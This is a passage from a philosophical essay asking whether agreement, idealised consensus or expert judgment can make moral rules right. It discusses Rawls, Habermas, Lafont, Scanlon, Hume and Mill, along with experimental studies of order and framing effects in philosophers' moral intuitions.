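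The ancient assembly's law on debt slavery was legally valid, but it would not be legitimate by this standard, because nobody could reasonably expect the slaves to endorse it. Rawls also wants a constitution to take slavery off the political agenda, so that no later majority can vote to bring it back.

### Whether a theory of justice can do without truth

The philosopher Joseph Raz objected in 1990 that "there can be no justice without truth," because nobody can recommend a theory of justice without claiming that it is true, or at least valid. Siscoe and Schaefer quote his argument in *Incoherent but Reasonable* before answering it. Suppose a citizen asks why she should accept Rawls's principles, and Rawls replies that she and her neighbours can all agree on them, which will make their society stable and united. His reply relies on the claim that a theory of justice for their society should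 achieve stability and unity. If that claim is correct, the principles are valid because they achieve those things, but if it is wrong, he has given her no reason to accept them.

According to Siscoe and Schaefer, Rawls deliberately leaves his theory incomplete so that citizens can complete it in different ways. A church member can say that the principle of toleration is true because God wills it, while a follower of Mill will explain its truth differently. Another citizen may be a noncognitivist, who thinks that political judgements are neither true nor false but can support toleration as firmly as the others do. If she also had to call the principle true, the agreement would lose a reliable supporter over a question of philosophy rather than politics.

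This answers part of Raz's objection. Each citizen has a reason to accept the principles, and Rawls held only that citizens could leave the truth of the principles out of their public justifications, not that it was unimportant. But the reply doesn't explain why agreement among these citizens should give the state a right to enforce anything.

Estlund, who is otherwise sympathetic to Rawls, presses this point. Rawls requires political principles to be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, and reasonable citizens may well accept that requirement. But if the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, all believed that only Branch Davidians' objections count, their standard would pass its own test too. To prefer Rawls's standard, one has to hold that the acceptance of reasonable citizens really does have this moral importance. Estlund concludes that Rawls must put this one principle forward as true,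 but can stay silent about whether any others are true. He means "true" in a minimal sense, in which "all people are equal" is true if and only if all people are equal.

Siscoe and Schaefer answer that a shared practical aim is enough to single out reasonable citizens. If we want a fair society of free and equal people, we should use the standard that serves this aim, and we needn't claim that the standard is true. They also point out that a noncognitivist can't accept that political principles are true, even in the minimal sense. This is a problem for Estlund because he requires his own principle to be both true and acceptable to every reasonable citizen, so the noncognitivist's objection would defeat it.

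On the main question, though, Estlund has the better argument. The imagined Branch Davidian doesn't share the aim, but the state will still force him to obey. Officials who do this must assume they are right to discount his objection, even if they avoid the word "true".

### Who counts as reasonable

In Rawls's definition, reasonable people are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation among equals and to keep to them. They also accept that people who reason conscientiously can disagree about religion and morality, because the evidence is complicated and their life experiences differ.

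Suppose a tenth of the citizens in the tolerant country belong to a sect that wants the state to punish heretics. They aren't reasonable in this sense, so their rejection of toleration doesn't break the overlapping consensus. Critics object that Rawls secures the agreement by leaving out the people who would refuse it. Besch (2004), in *On Practical Constructivism and Reasonableness*, argues that Rawls and like-minded liberals give "reasonable" a substantive meaning that they have not justified.

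The objection goes too far if it means that the agreement is true by definition. People who are willing to offer fair terms can still disagree about which terms are fair, such as how much the rich should pay in tax. But the definition excludes in advance anyone who denies that others are entitled to fair terms.

The second half of the definition may exclude many more people. The philosopher Leif Wenar, whom Edenberg discusses, argued that many religions teach that anyone with a clear mind and an open heart can see the truth, so their members could hardly accept that conscientious people reason well and still miss it. Edenberg replies that Rawls was only suggesting why decent people disagree, and that "reasonable" is mainly a moral term. In her view, a believer may think her neighbours are plainly mistaken about God and still count as reasonable if she deals with them fairly. This reading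 includes most religious people, but it makes the role of fairness in the definition even more obvious.

Every view based on agreement has to discount some refusals. If the sect's refusal counted, a tenth of the citizens could block toleration for everyone, just as a creditor with a veto could block the repeal of debt slavery. The sect's members also want a power over others that they would hate others to have over them. These are good reasons to deny them a veto, and they can lose it without losing their other rights. Rawls holds that the principles of justice determine how far society should tolerate unreasonable doctrines, so the sect can presumably still hold its services.

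The philosopher Jonathan Quong accepts more of the criticism. As Siscoe and Schaefer describe his view, the aim is to show liberals that liberalism is coherent and acceptable, so the argument doesn't fail if it persuades no one else. Rawls likewise declines to engage with people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth. This position is consistent, but it uses fairness to decide whose agreement counts, so that agreement can't be what makes fairness right.

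### Where the fairness premise comes in

The fairness premise, that everyone should have a voice in determining values, comes before any agreement. Rawls begins with the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens, which is why he thinks the laws must be justifiable to every citizen, and not just to creditors or members of the largest church. He also uses this idea in his definition of a reasonable person.

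Rawls finds this idea implicit in the public culture of democracies, in their institutions and the accepted ways of interpreting them. He doesn't try to prove it, but he doesn't regard it as an arbitrary assumption either. People who grow up with equal votes and equal rights in court already know the idea, so he can appeal to it without asking them to adopt a new philosophy. He conjectures that widely acceptable principles can be worked out from it.

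Chowcat (1997), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Reconciliation*, doubts that Rawls is entitled to assume so much agreement. People discover what they agree on through a political process, and they may find they agree on very little. If so, they need a voice before there is any shared conception of justice to appeal to.

Even if Rawls is right about democracies, the ancient city lacks his starting point. A reformer who looked for the ideas implicit in its institutions would find the idea that citizens are equal and slaves are property. Rawls can say that he was writing for democracies, since he holds that the aims of political philosophy depend on the society it addresses. He also leaves us free to condemn the city on our own moral or religious grounds. But the political conception alone gives the reformer no argument against slavery to offer her fellow citizens.

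Other philosophers try to defend the premise directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes defences based on autonomy, civic friendship, justice and, following Habermas, the presuppositions of argument. Many accept another defence, based on respect. Charles Larmore argues that if we make someone follow a rule solely by threatening him, we treat him merely as a means and ignore his capacity to reason. Larmore concludes that we should use force only on the basis of principles that are as justifiable to that person as to us.

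This argument applies to the slaves of the ancient city as well as to the citizens of a democracy. It can't depend on agreement among people who already respect one another, because the slave owner doesn't respect the slaves. It also doesn't give everyone a voice, because a king could free the slaves by decree and justify the decree to all his subjects.

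## Whether everyone could agree under ideal conditions and still be wrong

If the king can justify freeing the slaves to each of his subjects, they could all agree to it. But is freeing the slaves right because they could all agree to it, or could they all agree to it because it is right? Plato raised a similar question about piety in his dialogue the *Euthyphro*.

Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father, who tied up a hired labourer for killing a slave and left him in a ditch, where the labourer died. Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is pious, so Socrates asks him what piety is. He answers that it is what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel, so one may love what another hates. Euthyphro then revises his answer to require consensus, saying that piety is what *all* the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether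 the acts are pious because the gods love them.

Euthyphro says that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. Socrates replies that Euthyphro then still hasn't said what piety is. The gods must see something in these acts that makes them worth loving, and it can't be the gods' own love.

The same argument applies with everyone concerned in place of the gods and rightness in place of piety. If a rule is right only because everyone would agree to it, its rightness can't be their reason for agreeing. They also can't make a mistake. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) describes what this means for one person who holds that whatever he disapproves of is wrong for him. On his view, he can never have been mistaken, so he can never make moral progress and has no reason to reflect. Similarly, if agreement made rules right, a city that abolished slavery by common consent would have changed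 its mind without correcting an error.

If everyone would agree to a rule because it is right, mistakes and progress are possible again. But agreement is then at most evidence that the rule is right, as it is for moral realists, and we still have to explain what makes it right.

A defender of agreement can try to avoid both problems. People want a diamond because it is rare and glitters, not because it costs $1,000, and their desire for it sets the price. In the same way, citizens might refuse to accept debt slavery because it breaks up families, and their refusal might make it wrong. They would then have reasons for agreeing, even though nothing was right or wrong before they agreed. This view is more promising than either of Socrates' alternatives, but it depends on people responding to the right reasons. A defender would also need to explain why breaking up families isn't already enough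 to make debt slavery wrong.

### Describing the ideal conditions

Most defenders appeal to idealised rather than actual agreement, to make sure that people respond to the right reasons. In the city where even the slaves believed in slavery, these defenders would ask what the slaves would say under better conditions. Suppose we describe these conditions without using moral terms. Everyone knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors in reasoning, and nobody threatens or lies to anyone.

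One of the slaves is a steward who grew up believing that faithful service is the best life. He now learns that he could manage a farm as well as his owner does, and that people like him do so in other cities. He accepts this and still wants to belong to his master, because loyalty matters more to him than anything he could do with his freedom. If the other slaves feel the same, everyone in the city agrees under the stated conditions, and on this view slavery there is right. Most of us would still think the owners had wronged the slaves.

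The defender may doubt that anyone who knew the facts would choose this, and perhaps few would. But if agreement under these conditions is what makes something right, it isn't enough that slaves would usually object. The conditions don't guarantee what a well-informed person will care about.

Requiring that nobody has moulded the slaves' wishes would exclude too much, because all parents mould their children's wishes, including parents who teach their children to be honest. To say that the owners' training disqualifies the steward's consent, but that being taught honesty would not, we have to say that the owners had no right to train him as they did. That is a moral judgement close to the one we wanted to explain.

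We could instead require everyone to give equal weight to everyone's interests. No one would then agree to slavery, but only because the conditions now include a requirement that slavery violates. Similarly, saying that just judges would reach a verdict doesn't explain why it is just, because they would reach it based on what the defendant did.

A defender of the view that agreement can make something right can admit to assuming something moral and point out how much follows from it. If people who gave one another equal weight would agree on rules for loans, inheritance and promises, one moral assumption would explain many moral rules, as a few axioms can explain many theorems. That explanation would be worth having, but agreement couldn't be what makes the assumption of equal weight right, and the same is true of Rawls's idea of fairness.

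### Why someone who denies independent truth should idealise

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles someone who denies that there is an independent truth to find to appeal to how people would respond under ideal conditions. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument before answering it. Putting a fresh battery in your watch helps you tell the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But suppose the watch's reading determined the time. Then, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and changing the battery would achieve nothing. Similarly, improving the conditions under which people respond makes sense if their responses track something, but if their responses create the value, it is unclear what would count as an improvement.

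One reason to idealise is that theories based on people's actual responses give absurd results. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* makes the same point in discussing error and progress. Enoch accepts that idealising improves the results, but thinks a theory needs more in its favour than that, because we could construct any number of theories to give the answers we already believe.

Another answer is that we ordinarily find out more about something when we are unsure whether it is worth choosing. Enoch replies that we do this because we believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is something to find out. He grants that his objection doesn't apply to philosophers who admit that ordinary thinking about value assumes independent facts and who propose to revise it, since their view doesn't have to fit everything we now assume.

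Sobel defends idealisation for theories on which a person's own good depends on what she wants. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even though she would love it. We ask what she would want after tasting it so that her preference is about pineapple as it really is, rather than as she imagines it. We can ask this without looking for a fact about whether pineapple is good independently of her tastes. For the same reason, researchers testing which ice cream someone likes best have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and they don't need to have a correct flavour in mind. Sobel adds that nobody would choose full information to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

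Enoch was not persuaded, and he titled his rejoinder *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's answer seems right about ice cream, and it gives a defender of moral agreement a good reason to require information. For example, a creditor who consents to debt slavery without knowing what it is like hasn't really consented to it.

The need for accuracy justifies full information, but not the other ideal conditions. A creditor who knows exactly what the slaves suffer, and still prefers the law because it suits him, understands the option accurately. To discount his preference, or to insist that the slaves' refusal counts as much as his consent, we need a reason that has nothing to do with accuracy. Full information can therefore improve each person's choice, but it doesn't determine how to combine the choices of people who want different things.

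### Habermas on rightness and truth

Habermas at first explained both truth and moral rightness by what everyone would agree to in an ideal discussion. By 1999 he had given up this account of truth, but he kept it for rightness in "Rightness versus Truth", an essay in *Truth and Justification*.

Lafont (2002), in *Realismo y constructivismo en la Teoría moral kantiana*, quotes at length Habermas's reasons for treating norms differently from facts. He argues that factual statements are about a single objective world that doesn't depend on us, so even the best-justified statement may be false. For example, astronomers before the telescope could have held a perfect discussion about Jupiter and still missed its moons. Norms belong to a world of relationships that people create by what they do, and Habermas thinks there is nothing outside the discussion for a norm to match. He says that calling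 a norm right means that people would recognise it as valid under ideal conditions of justification. Braga (2011), in *Habermas e a questão do realismo moral*, calls this a purely epistemic concept because it reduces the norm's validity to its acceptability.

On Habermas's account, people can't all agree under ideal conditions and still be wrong. They can be wrong in real discussions, which fall short of the ideal, and he holds that they should keep looking for a single right answer. He hopes in this way to allow for error without accepting moral facts that are independent of us.

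The contrast between the two worlds supports this less than it seems to. People made the law on debt slavery and can repeal it, but they don't decide whether debt slavery breaks up families or whether people can live well without their freedom.

The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer had already criticised the role of consensus in *Ethik und Dialog* ("Ethics and Dialogue", 1986). Like Tugendhat, he argued that a consensus gets its force from the reasons behind it and isn't a further reason itself. Since a new argument may turn up later, people can agree for the best reasons available and still be mistaken, however fair the discussion was. Ferrara's *Critical Theory And Its Discontents* takes Wellmer's book as a starting point for assessing critical theory, the tradition of social criticism to which Habermas belonged, after Habermas had placed rational consensus at its centre.

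Wellmer also objected that the universalisation principle demands too much knowledge, since nobody could foresee all the effects that even a rule about repaying loans would have on each person. Holmes (2008), in *As objeções de Albrecht Wellmer à ética do discurso*, builds on these criticisms and suggests basing morality on the ways people recognise one another in society. Kettner writes in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* that neither Apel nor Habermas had a theory of what makes a reason good. This is a large gap if Wellmer is right that a judgement is right because of the reasons for it.

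### A fair discussion with a bad result

Lafont turns the point about new arguments into a dilemma. Suppose that creditors, debtors and former slaves meet to replace the law on debt slavery. They talk for a month, nobody feels pressure to agree, and they answer every objection. They all accept a law under which a lender may take a third of the borrower's next harvest and nothing more. Nobody foresees that lenders will lend only to farmers on the fertile land by the river. Ten years later the hill villages, where harvests often fail, can't borrow seed and are starving.

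If the discussion met the ideal conditions, Habermas has to say that the law was right when they agreed to it, and perhaps that it became wrong once people learned about the villages. Lafont replies that when learning more about a norm leads us to judge it unjust, we say that it was unjust and we hadn't noticed, not that it used to be just and has become unjust.

If the discussion wasn't ideal because people lacked this knowledge, then ideal conditions must include foreseeing every consequence and every argument that anyone will ever discover. Lafont points out that we have no idea what such conditions would be like. They would also make discussion pointless, because someone who couldn't be wrong about justice wouldn't need to convince anyone else. A norm would be right if people who were bound to get it right would accept it, which is true but doesn't explain anything.

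Habermas says that people can apply his test only with the information they have, and that a norm's passing is relative to the time and to what people know then. Lafont infers that passing the test shows that a norm is justified but doesn't make it right. The case of the hill villages supports her, because the people at the meeting were fully justified in accepting the law but were still wrong.

Lafont also thinks that Habermas comes close to making rightness a matter of decision. He traces the assumption of a single right answer to a "decision" to treat rightness as if it were truth. He then says that the word is misleading, but according to Lafont he offers no other explanation. If whatever people decide under fair conditions is right because they have decided it, there is nothing left for them to know. Tugendhat had drawn the same conclusion and accepted it for collective decisions, which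 he saw as acts of will. Habermas couldn't accept it, because he wanted to show that moral knowledge exists.

Christopher McMahon reaches a similar result by a different argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. If a norm's validity depends on a joint judgement by everyone it affects, each participant has to wait for the others before judging, so none of them has a reason to judge for themselves. And if a creditor later rejects the ban on debt slavery, the ban no longer has everyone's agreement, so it is no longer valid and nobody can tell him he is mistaken. This is a decisive objection to a theory based on actual agreement. Habermas can avoid it by saying that the creditor would still accept the ban under ideal conditions, but then he has to answer Lafont's question about what those conditions are.

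Lafont's own solution is to make discourse ethics a form of realism. She holds that a norm is just if and only if it is equally in everyone's interest, and that discussion is our best way of finding out whether it is. This doesn't require mysterious moral objects. The realist and the sceptic both believe that people have interests, but they disagree about whether there are some that no rational being could give up. If there are, a norm either protects these interests equally for everyone or it doesn't, whatever people have agreed. She admits that whether such interests exist is an open, empirical question, and says that if they did not, calling norms just or unjust would make no sense.

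López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, rejects this realist reading and argues that it leads to problems that are hard to solve within discourse ethics. He looks to the procedure itself to distinguish a rational agreement from a mere compromise between interests.

Lafont's view deals well with debt slavery, since it is hard to name a need of the creditor's that is comparable to the debtor's freedom. It helps less with inheritance, where a landowner and a tenant can each have all they need to live as rational beings and still want different laws. A sceptic could also question the word "equally", accepting that everyone has an interest in freedom but asking why the steward's interest should count as much as his owner's. Lafont treats this equal weight as part of what "just" means, so her account, too, starts from equality.

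### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives agreement a different role in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His view, contractualism, is that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. He has in mind people who are looking for principles that others with the same aim couldn't reasonably reject.

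In a 1982 essay, Scanlon explained why he asked what people could reject instead of what they could accept. A self-sacrificing person might reasonably accept a great hardship for the sake of others. But he could also reasonably reject it if other principles would spare him the hardship without burdening anyone else as much. The steward accepts his position, but he has strong reasons, whether or not he cares about them, to reject the principle that lets others own him. Scanlon can therefore condemn slavery even in a city where everyone, however well informed, agrees to it.

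He can do so because he no longer relies on what anyone would actually agree to. Critics have asked what agreement then contributes. If someone tortures a baby for fun, the act seems wrong because of the baby's suffering. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson said she couldn't believe that what makes it wrong is that a system of rules acceptable to everyone would forbid it. Other critics argue that the reference to agreement is redundant. The reason nobody could reasonably accept a principle permitting such torture is that it causes terrible pain for no good purpose, and they think this already fully explains why the torture is wrong.

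Scanlon replied that his formula describes what wrongness is, and that he never meant it to replace the features that make an act wrong. The baby's suffering makes the torture wrong, and it also makes it reasonable to reject any principle that allows the torture. To be wrong is to be unjustifiable to others in this way. This answers Thomson, but it also means that the torture is wrong because of the suffering, not because people would agree to forbid it.

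He later changed his mind under the influence of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had suggested that being unjustifiable to others is one of the things that make acts wrong. On this view, the suffering makes the act unjustifiable, which in turn makes it wrong. Both explanations can be true, just as a window can break both because a stone hit it and because a boy threw the stone.

One of Scanlon's own examples makes it easier to see whether the middle step makes a difference. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed and he is receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match will last another hour. If we add up the viewers' disappointment, the total might outweigh his pain if the audience is large enough. But Scanlon asks what each person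 could say against a principle. No single viewer can object to the interruption as strongly as Jones can object to an hour of shocks, so the station must rescue him.

Here the requirement to justify principles to each person changes the answer, so it isn't redundant. A critic can still say that small pleasures don't add up to a reason for leaving someone in agony, and that this would be true even if nobody had to justify anything to anyone. These explanations are hard to choose between because they lead to the same verdict. Scanlon's has the advantage of connecting this case with many others in which we think it matters that a particular person has to bear the burden.

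But his reply to Socrates is less ambitious than it looks. He holds that there are truths about what people have reason to do, and he doesn't derive these from agreement. So a whole society could discuss a principle under excellent conditions and still be wrong about it, because it misjudged the strength of someone's reasons for rejecting it.

### Whether institutional facts can be unjust

Ferber tries to do without such independent moral truths. He wants to explain how moral statements can be correct and also serve as commands. His difficulty is David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. If "killing is wrong" only stated a fact, no command would follow from it. But if it only expressed a feeling, we couldn't explain why other people may punish a killer who doesn't share that feeling.

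Ferber therefore treats the wrongness of killing as an institutional fact, like a marriage. A couple who marry take on obligations because the rules that make their words count as a marriage include those obligations. Similarly, a community's rules make killing count as wrong, and the ban is part of what "wrong" means. He thinks these rules seem to exist independently of us because we have forgotten that human beings made them, and that this appearance helps make them effective.

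This account gives Ferber a way to criticise some institutions. He says almost no state would now dare to claim officially that genocide is permissible, so the community whose rules count includes nearly all of humanity. A government that legalises murder can therefore violate a moral rule even if its own officials obey the law. But this criticism works only if the wider community has the better rule. When slavery was normal everywhere, a critic of slavery had no wider community to appeal to.

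Ferber accepts that some institutional facts are morally wrong. He proposes what he calls institutional utilitarianism, under which an institution is right if it produces happiness, pleasure or utility, and wrong if it produces the opposite. He condemns discrimination, for example, because it doesn't bring about the greatest happiness and may make most people unhappy.

With this test he can condemn the assembly's law even if every community in the world had a similar one. But his verdict then depends on how much happiness the law produces. Suppose 1,000 slaves each lose 50 units of happiness, and 99,000 citizens each gain one unit from cheaper bread. The citizens gain 99,000 units in all and the slaves lose 50,000, so slavery passes the test. In practice slavery probably causes far more misery than this, but the steward's claim not to be owned shouldn't depend on how much others benefit from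 owning him.

Besides utility, Ferber relies on a demand for generalisation, which he calls an axiomatic demand of practical reason. If it is wrong for anyone to kill a rich aunt for her money, it is wrong for me, even though I would inherit. This rules out making exceptions for oneself. But Aristotle could accept this demand and still defend slavery, by saying that anyone who is a slave by nature should have a master.

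Another question is where the tests get their authority. If it is only an institutional fact that institutions should promote happiness, another community could have a different test, and its slavery might pass that test. If the test holds for every community, including those that reject it, at least one moral standard doesn't depend on what a community has made. Ferber needs such a standard to call an institution unjust when everyone living under it accepts it.

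## Who counts as a competent judge

An expert might see that an institution is unjust even when everyone living under it accepts it, as a visiting violinist might hear that a whole town's orchestra plays flat. But we can only rely on experts if we know who they are. On the strong account of excellence, the better violinist is the one competent judges agree in preferring. We would naturally describe competent judges as people who can tell good playing from bad. The better violinist is then whichever one is preferred by people who can recognise the better violinist. This is circular, and would be just as true if good playing meant playing as loudly as possible.

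The circular definition becomes a problem when people disagree. Suppose two groups each choose a jury, and one group loves constant vibrato while the other finds it vulgar. If each group counts only people who share its taste as competent, both juries will be unanimous, and the definition gives us no reason to prefer either verdict.

Someone who treats expert agreement as evidence can accept this, because she can check the experts against whatever else she knows about good playing. But if she treats their agreement as the only criterion of excellence, or as what makes playing excellent, she has to describe the judges without mentioning excellence.

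### Hume and the key in the wine cask

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to describe a competent judge. He thought beauty exists in the mind of the person contemplating a thing, not in the thing itself, which seems to make everyone's taste equally good. Yet he noticed that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He therefore looked for a standard in the people who judge.

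In Hume's account, a true judge has the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose, and the delicate taste to notice small qualities in a mixture. She has practised judging the art in question, compared many works, and put aside prejudices such as friendship with the author. Few people have all five merits, but the joint verdict of those who do is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

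Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of well-regarded wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

People could find the key without knowing whether the wine was good, so it independently proved that the kinsmen could taste what others missed. We could test a juror's ear the same way, by putting one string slightly out of tune and asking whether she notices. But the key doesn't show that a trace of leather makes wine worse. A drinker who noticed the leather and enjoyed it would have an equally delicate palate. The kinsmen didn't fully agree either, since each missed what the other tasted.

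Hume thinks general rules can prove a critic right in the arts, as the key found at the bottom of the barrel does for the wine tasters in his story, who had detected iron and leather. He regards these rules as observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century London, so fashion and influential friends can't explain his reputation. If a critic misses a beauty in a new poem, we can show him the same principle in a poem he already admires.

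Hume also raised an objection to his own view by asking how we can tell true critics from pretenders. He answered that this is a question of fact, not of sentiment. We can find out whether a critic has practised or is a friend of the author, even if we sometimes argue about it. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, defends Hume because he offers a way to identify good art that is logically independent of the judges' verdict. Lasting admiration in many countries seems to be one such way.

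This avoids the circularity, but it gives the judges a smaller role. If a poem is good because it pleases people everywhere when nothing interferes, critics merely notice this sooner than the rest of us. Their agreement is evidence that the poem is good, but it doesn't make the poem good.

Deciding whose pleasure counts is also circular. Hume says that the coarsest painting would delight a peasant, and that only someone used to "superior beauties" finds common ballads harsh. To discount the peasant's delight, we must already know which beauties are superior. Zahrádka, who examines the idea of an artistic canon, argues that theories of an ideal critic either are circular or depend on a particular social practice. Violin juries depend on such a practice, since conservatoires train the jurors and largely agree on what to teach them.

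Hume accepted that true judges could disagree about some things. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age, and Hume says no standard can settle a difference when neither side is to blame for it. He might have said the same of the violinists who preferred a grand style of playing Bach in 1955 and their successors who preferred a dance-like one.

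### Mill and the people who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill needed judges for the narrower question of which pleasures are better. He held that actions are right in so far as they promote happiness, and that some pleasures are better than others in quality as well as quantity. The more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these people disagree, the majority's judgment is final. Gibbs's *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (1986) notes that the same judges also measure quantity. Mill saw no other way to find out which of two pains is worse.

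Mill's test does not start out circular, because we can find out whether someone has both read poetry and played cards without deciding which is better. If a fool prefers his own pleasures to those of Socrates, Mill can say that the fool has tried only one kind.

People who have tried both kinds of pleasure and choose the lower are a harder case for Mill. He says some of them give in to temptation while knowing better, as people do when they ruin their health. That is fair, since people don't always choose what they think best. But others are enthusiastic about everything noble when they are young and become lazy as they get older. Mill replies that they lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they gave themselves up to the lower ones. He compares this capacity to a tender plant and says it soon dies if people don't use it.

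Suppose a man of fifty can no longer follow a string quartet he used to love. That is evidence that he has lost a capacity, whichever pleasure he now prefers. But suppose he follows it as well as ever, is moved by it, and would still rather play cards. Mill could disqualify him as a judge only by treating that preference as proof of a lost capacity. The competent judges would then all prefer the higher pleasures because we had excluded everyone who didn't.

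A similar doubt applies to the people who pass the test. A scholar who was bored by an evening of cards may never have been able to enjoy the game as her neighbours do, in which case she too knows only one side of the comparison.

### From music to morals

Neither Mill nor Hume designed his test for moral verdicts. Mill asks his judges to compare pleasures apart from their moral attributes and consequences. Hume expects a critic to make allowances for the customs of other ages, but not for their morals. He can't enjoy the inhumanity of some characters in ancient poetry, and he thinks that someone confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it for any writer. This is understandable, but Aristotle was confident of his moral standard too, and Hume's rule lets a critic keep his moral convictions while giving up his other prejudices.

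Mill's test applies to part of the question about slavery. Someone who has been both enslaved and free is a competent judge of which life is better to live, and Aristotle was not. But her verdict doesn't settle the moral question of how much the slave's loss should count against the creditor's gain.

Tugendhat treated being a good person as a form of excellence that people can have to a greater or lesser degree, like skill at the violin. But violinists have teachers who broadly agree on what to teach, and competitions in which they play the same pieces to the same jury, while morality has no equivalent of either. Aristotle defended slavery even after about twenty years in Plato's Academy, which probably offered as good a training in ethics as anyone could get at the time.

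Moral agreement is also often very general, as it was across the 60 societies Curry and colleagues studied, and Hume gives one reason for this. Writers of every nation praise justice, but the word "justice" already implies praise, so a panel of moral experts who unanimously recommended it would tell us very little. Writers disagree more about particular cases. Homer's Ulysses seems to enjoy lying and often does it for no advantage, while the French writer François Fénelon, retelling the story some 2,400 years later, has Ulysses' son risk his life rather than lie.

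There is still a reasonable case for moral expertise. Moral philosophers spend their careers on questions that most people consider only when they have to. They know the standard arguments and objections, and they notice when someone uses a word in two senses or applies a principle to others but not to himself. When a hospital committee discusses whether to switch off a patient's ventilator, a member who can explain the arguments for and against distinguishing killing from letting die may keep the others from talking past one another, whatever the right decision is.

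One objection to relying on skill in moral reasoning is that people can also use it to defend a bad conclusion, and nothing shows afterwards who was right. Sympathy and experience may also matter more than study. A nurse who has sat with many dying patients may see what is at stake for a particular patient more clearly than a philosopher does. It is easy to believe that some people are better than others at parts of moral thinking, but much harder to identify a group whose verdicts should settle moral questions.

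### Testing the experts without knowing the answers

A researcher would have to know the right answers to check directly whether ethicists judge better than other people. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields on eight matters, including vegetarianism, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of them. Stricter views are better only if they are right, so this result can't show that ethicists judge better unless we already know the right answers.

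We can sometimes detect a judge's error without knowing the right answer. If a wine judge gives the same wine two different scores on the same evening, at least one of the scores is wrong. Researchers can test moral judgment in a similar way, by changing a detail that shouldn't matter morally and seeing whether people's verdicts change.

Early experiments found that irrelevant factors often influenced people's intuitions. Rini notes in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the participants had no extensive philosophical training, so defenders of expertise could reply that trained philosophers would do better. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), this reply must show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors are less likely to influence them.

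Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of cases in different orders. In one pair, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In another, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer him one. A third type of case concerned the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel 2011) reports that 54 per cent of philosophers gave a particular response to this third type in one order, and 73 per cent in the other. Among those with doctorates in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent. These order effects were about as large as those for non-philosophers.

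Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar. Some participants saw a version of Push with a trapdoor instead. Half of the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering.

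The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push did. Philosophers showed about the same shift as everyone else. The instruction to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but didn't reduce the effect. Among 99 professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated their two cases equally rose from 26 per cent with Switch first to 56 per cent with Switch second. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42 to 52 per cent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn that this difference may be due to chance, but the results don't show that specialists are less affected by order.

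Wording had an even larger effect. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. For the disease, one programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. When the options were worded in terms of people saved, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79 per cent when they were worded in terms of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect of wording were affected just as much.

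In 2012 the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, from 46 to 62 per cent. That result did not hold up in 2015, when the figures were 59 and 62 per cent and the difference was in the opposite direction. So there is good evidence that order influences philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it influences their principles.

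In a preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five influences on the judgments of moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. One version of the question asked whether he should make a noise "which will result in" the five being saved, and the other mentioned the fisherman being killed instead. The wording had a statistically significant effect only on laypeople. Wiegmann later said that this result would not survive a correction for the number of tests, though he would bet that it holds up. Across all five cases, framing influenced both groups. The effect on philosophers was somewhat smaller, but the difference could be due to chance.

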